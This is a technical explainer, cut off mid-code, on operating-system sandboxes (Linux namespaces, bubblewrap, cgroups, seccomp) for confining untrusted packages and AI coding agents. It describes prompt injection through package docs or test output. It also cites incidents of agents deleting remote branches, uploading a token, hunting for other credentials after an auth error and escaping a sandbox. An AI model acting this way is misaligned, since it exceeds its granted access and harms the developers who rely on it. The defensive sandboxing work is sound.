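# Operating-system sandboxes for untrusted code: namespaces, seccomp, Landlock, pledge and macOS sandbox-exec

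## What an operating system can restrict, and why untrusted code needs it

An operating-system sandbox enforces limits on a program and its child processes. The limits can cover which files the program may read or change, which network addresses it may contact and which requests it may make of the operating system. Linux, OpenBSD and macOS all include mechanisms for setting such limits, and web browsers have used them for years to contain the code that displays web pages. A newer use is to confine coding agents, which are AI models that edit files and run commands to carry out programming tasks. In *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for such agents, Prasakis notes that the agents of four large AI companies, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build, come with their own sandboxes. In an informal survey, he found that fewer than 40% of 68 agent users ran their agent in a sandbox, though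 he recruited respondents largely through his own professional and university circles and treats the figure as anecdotal.

### Processes, the kernel and system calls

A process is a running program together with its memory and a record of the user it runs for. On Linux, an operation called fork typically creates a new process by copying an existing one. The copy can then use a second operation, execve, to replace its program with a different one. The process receives its ID number at the fork and keeps it across the execve, according to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*. This two-step start is useful for sandboxing because a launcher can restrict the copy before loading the untrusted program.

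The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and handles programs' requests. A process can do arithmetic in its own memory without help, but it must send the kernel a request, known as a system call, to open a file, make a network connection or start another process. Programs usually make system calls through library functions. If the kernel refuses a call, the library function returns −1 and reports an error code, according to the Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)*. The program then continues and may try something else.

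System calls are a good place for a limit because every program has to use them, whatever language it's written in. But the kernel can base its decision only on the type of call, its arguments and the identity of the process. It can determine that a process is trying to send 400 bytes to a certain address, but not that the bytes are a password or why the process is sending them. An operating system can therefore restrict access to files, addresses, devices and other processes, but it can't base those restrictions on the purpose of the access. The kernel checks file permissions when a process opens a file, then returns a file descriptor, a number the process uses for later reads and writes. It doesn't repeat this check when a process uses a descriptor it already holds.

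The Linux manual's list of system calls, which covers the kernel up to version 5.14, has more than 300 entries, although some exist only on particular processors and kernel developers have removed others. Any program can trigger the kernel code that handles these calls, and this code makes up a large part of the kernel's attack surface, the code that an attacker's program can reach and might exploit.

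### The rule that a program may do what its user may do

Traditional Unix systems divide processes into two classes, as the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)* describes. Processes run by the administrator account, root (user ID 0), bypass all of the kernel's permission checks. For every other process, the kernel compares the process's user and group IDs with the permissions on the file or other resource. It doesn't check which program the process is running, so a text editor, a game and a compiler started by the same person all have that person's full access.

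This rule suited machines that many people shared, where the main worry was that one user would read another's files. For example, SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote computers, can prove a user's identity with a private key, usually a file in a hidden folder of the home directory. Anyone who copies the file can log in as that user, unless a passphrase protects it. OpenSSH, the most common version of the tool, therefore ignores a private key that other accounts on the machine can read. When a user asked whether this was a bug, the OpenSSH developer Friedl replied in *Use of non-user readable (null password) private keys* (2001) that it was a feature, since many people confuse private with public keys and loosen the permissions on all kinds of files. The precaution helps protect the key from other accounts, but not from the user's own programs, because SSH is one of them and has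 to read the key.

The rule fails once a user runs code someone else wrote. JavaScript developers build projects from packages, bundles of reusable code that they download from a public registry with a tool such as npm. A package can include an install script, a command that prepares it for use, for instance by compiling part of it for the local machine. The script runs "with the same permissions as whoever ran npm install" (OpenSourceMalware, *cybersecurity startup publishes infostealers to npm*).

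OSV's *MAL-2026-11043* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, documents a theft by this route. The install script of an npm package named supplyhub read the user's private SSH key and environment variables (settings that a process receives when it starts, often including access tokens), then posted both to a fixed web address. None of this broke the Unix rule, because the script ran under the user ID that owned the key file, and an ordinary user may connect to any address on the internet. Inspecting the package once would not have been enough, because version 1.0.0 was clean, 1.0.1 sent out details of the machine, and 1.0.2 took the keys. Hiding the key file would not protect the environment variables, which are already in the process's memory, so the launcher must also remove the secret ones before it starts the untrusted program.

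Package managers have begun to restrict install scripts. The blogger Robert checked the dates in the npm registry and found that pnpm, a rival tool, stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default in January 2025, and that npm did the same with version 12 in July 2026. Older versions of npm still run them automatically. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm now runs a dependency's script only if the project's package.json file lists it as approved. Version 12 also stops fetching dependencies directly from Git repositories by default, because such a dependency could run its own code even when the user had switched scripts off.

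Attackers favour install scripts because these run before anyone uses the package, as GitHub explains in its account of recent attacks. Turning the scripts off only delays a malicious package's code until the developer runs the program or its tests, and the code then has the same access to the keys as before.

### A coding agent installs packages and runs the tests

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a JavaScript project on a laptop. The agent runs `npm install` to fetch the packages and then `npm test` to check its work. Under npm 12, `npm install` runs only the dependency scripts that the project has approved, but `npm test` loads the packages and runs their code under the developer's user ID.

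npm's approval list is a weak barrier against the agent itself. At the end of an installation, according to npm's documentation, the tool prints the names of the packages whose scripts it skipped, so that the user can review them. An agent that sees a failed build may decide to approve the scripts on that list. It has the access to do so, since the approvals sit in a file inside the project, which the agent has to be able to edit.

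The two commands need far less than the Unix rule gives them:

| Resource | What the task needs | What the Unix rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| System libraries and programs | Read | Read |
| The project folder | Read and write | Read and write |
| The rest of the home directory | No writing | Read and write |
| SSH keys and other credentials | Nothing | Read and write |
| Network | The package registry | Any address |

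A sandbox for this task should enforce the policy in the middle column. Even this simple policy can cause problems. For example, npm keeps its download cache in the home directory by default, so the developer must either make an exception for the cache folder or move the cache into the project.

### Malicious code, mistakes and prompt injection

In this example, a package may contain malicious code, as supplyhub did. The agent may also make a mistake or be steered by prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. A package's documentation or the output of a failing test could contain such text.

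Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such mistakes from the company's internal incident log. Agents deleted remote repository branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster and attempted to alter a production database. Anthropic distinguishes honest errors about what an action will affect from overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. In one overeager case, an agent met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens it could use. The system calls involved are close to those of supplyhub's script, since in both cases a process with the user's ID opens files that hold the user's credentials. Anthropic also lists the possibility of a misaligned model, one with a goal of its own, which it had not seen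 in practice when it wrote the post.

Sources of untrusted code sometimes overlap. OSV's *MAL-2026-4206* describes a package named deployment-key-auditor that posed as a tool for AI agents. Its install script read SSH keys and shell histories, and the package also offered functions whose descriptions invited the user or the agent to hand over private keys.

A kernel limit applies to all of these cases alike, because the kernel decides based on the process and its request, not the reason for the request. A sandbox that denies access to the key file blocks a thieving script, an agent looking for a way past an error and an agent obeying planted text. Prasakis bases his threat model on this, treating the agent as the adversary and calling the reason it turned hostile "immaterial". As an example of how far an agent can go, he cites an autonomous system at OpenAI that found and exploited a chain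 of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Written instructions offer no such guarantee. A developer can tell the agent never to touch the keys, but only the model itself enforces that instruction, and text it reads later can override it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and proposes treating the model as an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted actor whose requests something else must check. The paper covers general-purpose assistants and not coding agents, but the reasoning applies to both. The main alternative to a sandbox is to have the user or a second model approve each action. Approval by a second model has been the default in Claude Code on most plans since August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

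Because the kernel doesn't check why a program does something, it also can't block harmful uses of the access it permits. In the example, the agent can't delete remote branches because it can reach only the package registry. If the developer adds the Git server to the permitted addresses so that the agent can upload its work, the kernel will also let it delete branches. The agent can also overwrite anything in the project folder.

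### Five questions about any limit

The mechanisms on Linux, OpenBSD and macOS grew up separately and look quite unlike one another. Five questions make them comparable:

1. Who imposes the limit: the program itself, the process that starts it, or an administrator?
2. Does setting the limit require administrator rights?
3. Can anyone undo it once it is in force?
4. Do child processes and newly started programs inherit it?
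5. What happens on a violation?

For untrusted code, the first question is often decisive, since the author of a malicious package won't choose to restrict it. A mechanism that a program can only apply to itself still helps if a launcher can apply it and then start the untrusted program, but this works only if the new program inherits the restrictions, which is the fourth question. Inheritance also matters because `npm test` usually starts a shell, the shell starts the JavaScript engine, and the tests may start further programs. The fifth question affects how usable the sandbox is. An error code leaves the program running and lets the agent report the failure, whereas a killed process may leave little trace of the cause.

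Ordinary Unix file permissions do badly by this measure. A file's owner can set them without administrator rights. Child processes inherit the user ID that the kernel checks, except that some specially marked programs run with their owner's rights, often root's, whoever starts them. A violation produces an error. The problem is the third question, because the owner and every program running under the owner's ID can change the permissions back at any time. Removing all access to the SSH key before starting the agent would therefore give a developer very little protection, since the agent could restore it.

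### Capabilities and kernel security modules

Since version 2.2, Linux has refined the old rule by dividing root's powers into units called capabilities, which a process can hold or lack one by one. CAP_NET_ADMIN, for example, covers network configuration, while CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers so many operations that it could be called "the new root", according to the Linux man-pages. A service that gives up the capabilities it doesn't need can do less damage if an attacker takes it over. An ordinary user's process normally has no capabilities to give up, so this doesn't protect the SSH keys.

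Kernel security modules add further checks to the kernel's own. The Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Module Usage* notes that, despite the name, they are built into the kernel rather than loaded later. SELinux and AppArmor, two of the best known, enforce mandatory access control, in which the administrator sets a policy for the whole machine that binds even a file's owner. This would be a good answer to the third question, but it suits a server with a fixed set of services better than a developer who wants to confine one command for ten minutes.

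### The assumption that the kernel is sound

All of these mechanisms depend on the kernel being sound, because their checks run in the same kernel that the untrusted program calls. A program that exploits a kernel flaw may gain the kernel's own powers and be able to ignore every limit, and such flaws have been found. Prasakis classifies sandboxes by whether they share the host's kernel with the code they confine. Linux namespaces, Landlock and the macOS sandbox Seatbelt do, while a virtual machine gives that code a separate kernel, so an attacker must also break out of the software that runs the machine. He considers containers, which share the kernel, weaker than small virtual machines, but leaves the comparison with Seatbelt open because it depends on the threat. A sandbox that shares the kernel can still reduce the risk by limiting the system calls a program may make, because the program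 can't exploit a flaw in code it can't reach.

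## Linux namespaces: giving a process its own view of the system

A namespace is a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of resource, such as files or network interfaces. Unlike file permissions, which refuse requests, a namespace changes what a request refers to. When a process tries to open `/home/ana/notes.txt`, the kernel looks up the path in that process's file tree, which may have a different file at that path than other processes' trees do, or no file at all. Container tools such as Docker use namespaces to run many services on one server as if each had a machine to itself. Bubblewrap, a small program, confines a single command by starting it inside new namespaces, without administrator rights.

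### The eight types

The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types of namespace. A process belongs to one namespace of each type and normally shares all eight with most other processes on the system.

| Type | What it isolates | Arrived in Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | The mounted file systems, and so the file tree | 2.4.19 (2002) |
| UTS | The machine's hostname and NIS domain name | 2.6.19 (2006) |
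| IPC | System V shared memory and semaphores, and message queues | 2.6.19 (2006) |
| PID | Process ID numbers | 2.6.24 (2008) |
| Network | Network interfaces, addresses, routes and ports | 2.6.24 (2008), largely complete by 2.6.29 (2009) |
| User | User and group IDs, and capabilities | Begun in 2.6.23 (2007), open to ordinary users from 3.8 (2013) |
| Cgroup | The part of the control-group tree that a process can see | 4.6 (2016) |
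| Time | The clocks that count from startup, but not the calendar clock | 5.6 (2020) |

Four of these matter most to the developer who lets an agent run `npm test`. A new mount namespace lets the launcher leave the SSH key out of the file tree. A network namespace with no link to the outside stops the tests from sending anything out. A PID namespace hides the developer's other processes, which can also hold secrets. The kernel exposes the environment variables each process started with in `/proc`, and a process can normally read those of another process with the same user ID. A user namespace lets an ordinary user create the other three.

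### clone, unshare and setns

Programs manage namespaces with three system calls. `clone` creates a process, as fork does, but also accepts flags such as CLONE_NEWNET that put the process in new namespaces. `unshare` takes the same flags but moves the calling process into the new namespaces. `setns` moves the caller into an existing namespace, which the caller identifies by opening a file under `/proc/PID/ns/`, where PID is the ID of a process in that namespace. For PID namespaces, `unshare` and `setns` affect only the children that the caller creates later, because the kernel never changes the PID namespace of a running process.

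The initial contents of a new namespace depend on its type. A new mount namespace starts as a copy of its creator's, so it hides no files until the launcher changes the mounts. A new network namespace contains only a loopback device, which programs inside can use to communicate with each other. Child processes stay in their parent's namespaces unless they request new ones. The kernel removes a namespace when its last process leaves, unless something else, such as an open file descriptor, still refers to it.

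Creating seven of the eight types of namespace requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the broadest capability. Without this restriction, users could exploit setuid programs, which are marked to run with their owner's rights. For example, `sudo` runs as root and reads a file under `/etc` to decide who may use it. If any user could rearrange the file tree before starting `sudo`, it might follow a forged file instead. User namespaces remove this danger by limiting root's privileges to the namespace.

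### How a user namespace maps IDs

A process can have user ID 0 (root) inside a user namespace and an ordinary ID outside it. The file `/proc/PID/uid_map` lists how the IDs correspond. Each line contains three numbers: the first ID inside the namespace, the first ID outside it, and how many consecutive IDs the line covers. A line `a b n` maps ID a + k inside the namespace to ID b + k outside it, for every k from 0 to n − 1.

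Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)* works through an example for a user whose ordinary ID is 1000:

```
0 1000 1
```

The line maps user 0 inside the namespace to user 1000 outside. It covers only one ID, so no other user has an ID inside. A shell under this mapping appears inside to run as user 0, but files it creates in the project folder belong to user 1000. This is because the kernel translates IDs back to the initial user namespace, the one the machine starts with, before it checks permissions or records an owner. Files whose owner has no mapping, including everything the real root owns, appear inside to belong to user 65534, a placeholder.

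A process may write the map only once, and an ordinary user may write only a single line that maps their own ID. Mapping other IDs requires the capability CAP_SETUID in the parent namespace. Container tools use a helper with that capability to write lines such as `0 100000 65536`, which maps user 33 inside the namespace to user 100033 outside.

Group IDs have a map in the same format, but since Linux 3.19 an ordinary user has to disable the system call for changing groups before writing the map. Kernel developers added this rule to fix a security problem. A file's permissions can give its group less access than everyone else, so a member who leaves the group gains access. Only privileged processes could drop groups until user namespaces let every user do so.

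The user ID mapping alone does not protect the SSH key. The kernel translates the apparent root user back to user ID 1000, which owns the key, and allows the read. Only the mount namespace can keep the process from reaching the key.

### Administrator powers that count only inside

The process that creates a user namespace receives every capability in it. Kerrisk (2023), in *Linux Capabilities and Namespaces*, shows this with a small program run by user 1000. Before writing any ID mapping, the program prints the placeholder ID 65534 and a full set of capabilities. The same process has no capabilities in the namespace it came from, even if the real root started it.

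These two facts are consistent because the kernel records an owner for each namespace of the other seven types. The owner is the user namespace the creator belonged to at the time. When a process tries to change the hostname, the kernel finds the process's UTS namespace, looks up its owner and checks whether the process has CAP_SYS_ADMIN there. If the process has made its own UTS namespace, the check succeeds and the new name applies only inside that namespace. If it still shares the machine's original UTS namespace, the owner is the initial user namespace, where the process has no capabilities, so the kernel refuses.

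Some resources, such as the calendar clock and the set of loaded kernel modules, belong to no namespace, and changing them requires a capability in the initial user namespace. A process with root's powers inside a user namespace can override a file's permissions only if the file's owner and group are both mapped into that namespace, so under the map above it can't read the system's password hashes in `/etc/shadow`. The kernel also ignores the setuid bit on a program whose owner isn't mapped, which solves the problem with `sudo`.

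An ordinary user can therefore build a whole sandbox with one call to `clone`. If the flags specify a user namespace along with others, the kernel creates the user namespace first and makes it the owner of the rest. The new process can then mount file systems and configure the network, but only within the new namespaces. *Namespaces in operation, part 1* (Kerrisk, 2013) described user namespaces as one of the most complex namespace implementations to date. The final pieces went into Linux 3.8 after around five years of work, and a number of file systems still lacked support.

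The process can't use `setns` to return to its original user namespace, because that requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN there. But a process that stayed outside and has the creator's user ID holds all capabilities in the new namespace, so the developer can inspect or kill the sandbox.

### Building the sandbox with bubblewrap

For `npm test`, bubblewrap's command `bwrap` goes through these steps:

1. It creates a process in new namespaces and maps the developer's ID to itself (`1000 1000 1`), unless the caller asks for another number.
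2. It mounts a tmpfs, an empty file system held in memory, and makes it the root folder.
3. It adds the folders that the command needs by bind mounts. A bind mount makes an existing folder appear at a chosen place in the tree, without copying it.
4. It detaches the old file tree, gives up its capabilities and starts the command.

Bubblewrap starts quickly when it bind-mounts the laptop's own system folders, because it has no container image to prepare. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents in containers, found that starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of task time. Most of that startup time was spent translating user IDs in the container images, which averaged 3.5 GB.

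A command for the running example could look like this, on a distribution that keeps its programs and libraries under `/usr`:

```
bwrap \
  --unshare-all \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib \
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc \
  --dev /dev \
  --tmpfs /tmp \
  --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop \
  --chdir /home/ana/shop \
  --clearenv \
  --setenv PATH /usr/bin \
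  --setenv HOME /tmp \
  --new-session \
  --die-with-parent \
  npm test
```

Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*, a copy of the tool's manual page, defines the options:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--unshare-all` | Creates new user, IPC, PID, network, UTS and cgroup namespaces, skipping user and cgroup if the system doesn't allow them |
| `--ro-bind /usr /usr` | Shows the system's programs and libraries, read-only |
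| `--symlink` | Creates a link, so that a program looking for `/bin/sh` finds it under `/usr` |
| `--proc /proc` | Mounts a new `/proc`, which lists only the sandbox's own processes |
| `--dev /dev` | Provides a few basic devices, such as `/dev/null` |
| `--tmpfs /tmp` | Provides an empty temporary folder in memory |
| `--bind` | Shows the project folder, writable |
| `--chdir` | Starts the command in the project folder |
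| `--clearenv` | Removes the developer's environment variables, apart from the current folder |
| `--setenv` | Sets a variable: here, where to find programs and which folder to treat as home |
| `--new-session` | Disconnects the command from the terminal, so that it can't feed keystrokes to it |
| `--die-with-parent` | Kills everything in the sandbox if the process that started `bwrap` dies |

Bubblewrap has no option for creating a mount namespace because it always creates one. It leaves the time namespace shared. It also turns on no_new_privs, a one-way setting that stops a process from gaining privileges by starting a setuid program. The command runs without capabilities, so it can't undo the launcher's mounts. A real project may need more folders, such as parts of `/etc`, which the developer would add one at a time as tests fail.

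The same command doesn't work for `npm install`, which has to reach the package registry. Adding `--share-net` would give the sandbox full access to the laptop's network, so it could connect to any address an attacker chooses. Allowing only the registry requires a proxy outside the sandbox. The tests often benefit from having no connection. A test can still start a server and contact it over the loopback device, but it can't reach a database on the laptop outside the sandbox, because each network namespace has its own loopback.

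### Absent files and forbidden files

In this sandbox, bubblewrap created `/home/ana` only as a parent for the project folder, `shop`, which is its only entry. If a package tries to open `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, it fails with "No such file or directory" rather than "Permission denied". The agent can't undo this as it could a file permission, because no path in the sandbox leads to the key.

Building the view from nothing also means the developer does not have to list every secret. If Ana later installs a cloud tool that stores a token in her home directory, the sandbox excludes the token without any change to the command. A rule that blocked `.ssh` by name would miss it. The sandbox does not protect secrets inside the project folder, such as a `.env` file with database passwords, because the tests need that folder. A file descriptor that the launcher passes to the sandbox also still works,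 even if the file has no path there.

Files missing from the sandbox can confuse an agent. When a program reports that a configuration file doesn't exist, the agent may try to create it. The write can succeed, because the root folder is an ordinary writable file system in memory, but the file disappears when the sandbox ends, so it won't be there for the next command.

Namespaces do much better than file permissions on the five questions from the previous section. On systems that permit user namespaces, the launcher can impose the limits without administrator rights. Code inside the namespaces can't undo the limits, child processes inherit them, and a forbidden action usually returns an ordinary error that the agent can read.

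Bubblewrap's README stresses that the protection depends entirely on the arguments to `bwrap`, and warns that sandboxed code might use anything in its view to gain more access. Its example is the socket of D-Bus, the message system through which Linux desktop programs request services from one another. Code that can reach this socket can request that a service outside the sandbox run a command. The project folder poses a similar but delayed risk. If the tests change a build script there and Ana later runs it in her normal terminal, the script runs with all her rights.

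### Control groups: limits on memory, processor time and processes

Namespaces don't limit how much of the machine a process uses. A faulty test inside the sandbox can still make the whole laptop unusable if it keeps starting copies of itself or fills the memory.

Linux handles this with control groups, or cgroups. The kernel arranges processes in a tree of groups and enforces limits on each group and everything below it. In the current version, an administrator or a service manager sets the limits by writing to small files:

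- `memory.max` is a hard limit. If the group exceeds it and the kernel can't free enough memory, the kernel kills a process in the group.
- `memory.high` is a softer threshold, above which the kernel slows the group down and tries to reclaim memory.
- `cpu.max` limits processor time. The value `50000 100000` allows 50,000 microseconds in every 100,000, or half of one core.
- `pids.max` limits the number of processes and threads, which stops a test that copies itself endlessly.

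A cgroup namespace hides the rest of the tree but sets none of these limits. On distributions that use the service manager systemd, Ana can start the sandbox in a limited cgroup by putting `systemd-run --user --scope -p MemoryMax=6G -p TasksMax=500` before `bwrap`.

Measurements by Zheng and colleagues give a rough idea of how high to set the memory limit. They ran Claude Code on programming tasks in containers without limits, 111 times with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 times with Claude Haiku 4.5, and recorded memory use every second. The agent program itself stayed at about 185 MB. The commands it started, mainly tests and package installations, raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and the heaviest tasks reached 4 GB. These bursts lasted a second or two. In the most extreme task, the peak of 4,060 MB was 15.4 times the average.

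A limit near the average would therefore kill many test runs. A cloud provider that reserved the peak for every agent would leave over 90% of the memory idle, and the paper is mainly about this problem. On a laptop with one agent, the developer can set the limit above the expected peak, because `memory.max` doesn't reserve memory.

If the agent shares a group with its commands, the kernel may kill the agent and destroy the context it has built up over several minutes. The AgentCgroup system puts each command in its own group, slows or freezes the command before resorting to killing it, and sends the agent a plain-language explanation of what went wrong. Its developers tested it by replaying the memory use of three recorded tasks, which together needed about 1,233 MB, on a system with 1,100 MB. The kernel killed one of the tasks without AgentCgroup, but all three finished with it. This was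 a small test with no live agent, and the prototype needed kernel patches that were still under review. Ana can get part of the benefit with existing tools by limiting each command separately and keeping the agent outside those groups. If the kernel then kills the tests, the agent survives and sees that the command failed.

### Kernel code that only root could once reach

Every system call from inside the sandbox still goes to the laptop's one kernel. Namespaces change the results of some calls but don't block any, though a caller of bubblewrap can add a seccomp filter to do that. ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw* reports that a flaw called GhostLock entered the kernel in 2011, and that the security firm Nebula used it to gain root and escape from containers with only regular threading calls. Hiding files and network interfaces does not prevent such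 an attack.

User namespaces add to the kernel's attack surface. Some kernel code, such as the code for mounting file systems or setting firewall rules, was once available only to root. A flaw there was of little use to an attacker, who already had to control the machine to reach it. Now any user can create a user namespace, receive the necessary capability and call the same code, which exposes its flaws even when the permission checks work as intended.

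Murray (2023), in *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions via AppArmor in Ubuntu*, lists six such flaws from 2020 to 2022. Three required the power to add firewall rules, one required the power to mount a file system, and one required access to raw network packets. The sixth was in the handling of user namespaces. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, cites a Google report in which 44% of the exploits needed user namespaces created by an ordinary user.

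### The dispute over unprivileged user namespaces

Linux distributions disagree about whether ordinary users should be able to create user namespaces. Debian, Ubuntu and Arch Linux added a kernel switch, `kernel.unprivileged_userns_clone`, that can restrict this to root. The main Linux project had not accepted the change when Murray wrote.

Debian at first left the feature off for ordinary users. In December 2020, its kernel maintainer Hutchings told Debian users that this would change with Linux 5.10. Browsers and container managers could then build tighter sandboxes without running as root or relying on a setuid helper, and he judged that this benefit "probably" outweighed the risk. The Debian 11 release notes endorsed the decision more firmly. Debian's bug report *linux: disable user namespaces per default* (2022) asked for a return to the old setting and listed six flaws that the old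 setting would have blocked, four of which also appear on Murray's list. The feature is still on by default, according to the notes that Debian ships with bubblewrap.

Ubuntu chose to restrict user namespaces program by program. Murray argued that the switch was too blunt because it also broke legitimate software. He proposed using the security module AppArmor to allow user namespaces only for programs whose profile (the policy written for that program) permits them. Ubuntu introduced the restriction in versions 23.10 and 24.04. In the mailing-list thread *Linux: Disabling network namespaces*, Johansen (2024) quotes Garcia's explanation that in 24.04, a program without its own profile receives a default one, which denies it the use of capabilities inside the user namespace. A launcher without its own profile can't mount anything, so it can't build a sandbox.

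Deciding which programs to allow is difficult. Ubuntu's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* explains that the developers planned no profile for `unshare`, a command-line tool that runs any program in new namespaces, because malicious code could start itself through the tool and get around the rule. They raised a similar concern about `bwrap`, but blocking `bwrap` breaks the programs that depend on it. In September 2025, the rule stopped several parts of a test version of Ubuntu Desktop from creating their sandboxes, and the developers turned the rule off in the live system, according to Ubuntu's *Cannot unshare userns in livecd* (2025).

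Earlier that year, the security firm Qualys had reported three ways around the restriction. One weakness is that some permitted programs can start any other command, which then benefits from their permission. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* argues that these are not vulnerabilities, since a successful bypass gives an attacker only what most other distributions allow by default. That is fair, but it also means that the restriction hinders attackers without reliably stopping them. The same post suggests a purpose-built profile for `bwrap`. Ubuntu's *AppArmor* documentation still requires that programs needing user namespaces have explicit permission in their profile.

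A coding agent that includes its own copy of bubblewrap can run into this rule. According to a reply on a bug list for Edubuntu, an Ubuntu edition for schools, the copy must be in a fixed location for a profile to apply to it. Software that people can unpack anywhere has to turn the restriction off for the whole machine. An agent installed this way would weaken the laptop's protection against everything that runs outside the agent's sandbox.

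Defenders of the feature argue that restricting it only moves the risk. In a mailing-list post, smcv (2024) points out that without it, bubblewrap and the Chromium browser's sandbox would have to be setuid root, so a flaw in either could give an attacker root directly. With the feature on, the sandbox tools need no special rights, but everyone relies on more of the kernel being secure. According to the documentation of Debian's newest package, bubblewrap can no longer run setuid root because its developers considered that a security risk. A machine that blocks user namespaces for `bwrap` therefore can't use it to confine an agent that runs as an ordinary user.

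But the launcher and the untrusted code don't need the same access. If Ana adds `--unshare-user --disable-userns` to her command, bubblewrap uses a user namespace to build the sandbox and then prevents the processes inside from creating more. A malicious package has no capabilities of its own and can't obtain any in a new namespace, so it again can't reach the kernel code that was once reserved for root. The drawback is that when tests start Chromium, the browser can no longer set up its own sandbox inside Ana's.

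## seccomp: filtering system calls

The bubblewrap sandbox around `npm test` changes which files and network interfaces the tests can find, but the tests can still make any system call the kernel offers. Linux can limit these calls with seccomp, short for "secure computing". A process gives the kernel a short program, called a seccomp filter, which the kernel runs on every later system call to decide whether to carry it out. Filters reduce the kernel's attack surface, but their design makes them much worse at protecting particular files.

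### From four permitted calls to filters

Seccomp first appeared in Linux 2.6.12 in 2005. Its only mode, now called strict mode, allowed a process to make four system calls: `read`, `write`, `_exit` and `sigreturn`, which ends the handling of a signal. The kernel kills a process in this mode if it tries any other call. Kerrisk (2023), in *Seccomp*, explains that the developers intended it for long computations by untrusted code that receives its data through a pipe or socket opened beforehand. He also notes that a process could ask the kernel whether it was in strict mode, but the kernel killed any process that asked while in that mode, because strict mode forbids the call used to ask.

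`npm test` couldn't open any files under seccomp's original strict mode. Linux 3.5, released in July 2012, added filter mode, which lets a process supply its own rules. Chrome, Firefox, OpenSSH and Docker use filter mode.

Seccomp filters are programs written in BPF (Berkeley Packet Filter), a small instruction set created in 1992 to give the network monitoring tool tcpdump a fast way to pick out packets inside the kernel. A BPF filter can only jump forward, so it can't loop and always finishes. The kernel checks this before it accepts the filter. A filter can have at most 4,096 instructions. It keeps no memory between calls, so it can't allow a program's first network connection and refuse the second. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia et al., 2023) proposed more powerful filters, but *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini et al., 2026) reports that the change did not win enough support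 among kernel developers.

### One system call under a filter

Suppose a test tries to contact a server on the internet. It first has to create a socket, the endpoint of a connection, with the call `socket(AF_INET, SOCK_STREAM, 0)`. The first argument selects the kind of network, and AF_INET stands for the internet's older address format, IPv4. The call then goes through these steps:

1. The program puts the number of the call and its arguments into the processor's registers and hands control to the kernel. On 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, `socket` is number 41.
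2. The kernel copies this information into a record called `seccomp_data`.
3. The kernel runs every installed filter on the record, starting with the newest. Filters can read the record but can't change it.
4. Each filter returns an action. If the actions differ, the kernel applies the one with the highest precedence.

The record has four fields:

```
struct seccomp_data {
    int   nr;                   /* number of the system call */
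    __u32 arch;                 /* processor architecture */
    __u64 instruction_pointer;  /* place in the program that made the call */
    __u64 args[6];              /* up to six arguments */
};
```

The manual page *seccomp(2)* lists the possible actions in decreasing order of precedence. Their full names begin with SECCOMP_RET_.

| Action | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| KILL_PROCESS | Kills the whole process |
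| KILL_THREAD | Kills only the thread that made the call |
| TRAP | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal, which the program can handle |
| ERRNO | Skips the call and returns an error number that the filter chose |
| USER_NOTIF | Forwards the call to a supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox |
| TRACE | Notifies an attached tracing program, or returns an error if there is none |
| LOG | Records the call and carries it out |
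| ALLOW | Carries out the call |

Whoever writes a seccomp filter chooses how it responds to a violation. For a coding agent, ERRNO is usually better than killing the process, because the shell prints only "Bad system call" when the process is killed. Killing a single thread is worse still, because the rest of the program keeps running in a state its developers never planned for.

### Setting a filter that nobody can remove

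An ordinary user's process can install a filter only after it turns on no_new_privs, the one-way setting that bubblewrap also uses. Without this rule, an attacker could use a filter against setuid programs.

The attack relies on the ERRNO action. If a filter returns this action with error number 0, the kernel skips the call and reports success. Many setuid programs do one task as root and then call `setuid` to return to the ordinary user's rights. An attacker could install a filter that fakes the success of this call and then start such a program. The program would keep running as root, and the attacker might be able to make it do something harmful. Under no_new_privs, the kernel ignores the setuid bit when the process starts another program, so that program never becomes root. A process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN in its user namespace can install filters without no_new_privs.

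Child processes inherit their parent's filters, and the filters stay in force when a process replaces its program with `execve`. A launcher can therefore restrict itself and then start `npm test` under the same filters.

The kernel has no system call for removing a filter, because a malicious package would use it. Adding another filter can't loosen the restrictions, because the kernel applies the strictest result. A browser started by the tests, for example, can add filters to restrict its page-rendering processes further, provided the existing filters permit the calls that install new ones.

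### A filter that refuses internet sockets

The following filter, written in C with the kernel's macros, stops a program from creating internet sockets on a 64-bit Intel or AMD laptop. BPF_STMT makes an instruction that loads a value or returns a result. BPF_JUMP makes a comparison, and its last two arguments are the number of instructions to skip if the comparison is true and the number to skip if it is false.

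```
#define LOAD(field) BPF_STMT(BPF_LD | BPF_W | BPF_ABS, \
                             offsetof(struct seccomp_data, field))
#define IF_EQ(value, yes, no) \
        BPF_JUMP(BPF_JMP | BPF_JEQ | BPF_K, value, yes, no)
#define IF_GE(value, yes, no) \
        BPF_JUMP(BPF_JMP | BPF_JGE | BPF_K, value, yes, no)
#define RETURN(action) BPF_STMT(BPF_RET | BPF_K, action)

struct sock_filter filter[] = {
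  /*  0 */ LOAD(arch),
  /*  1 */ IF_EQ(AUDIT_ARCH_X86_64, 0, 8), /* other architecture: go to 10 */
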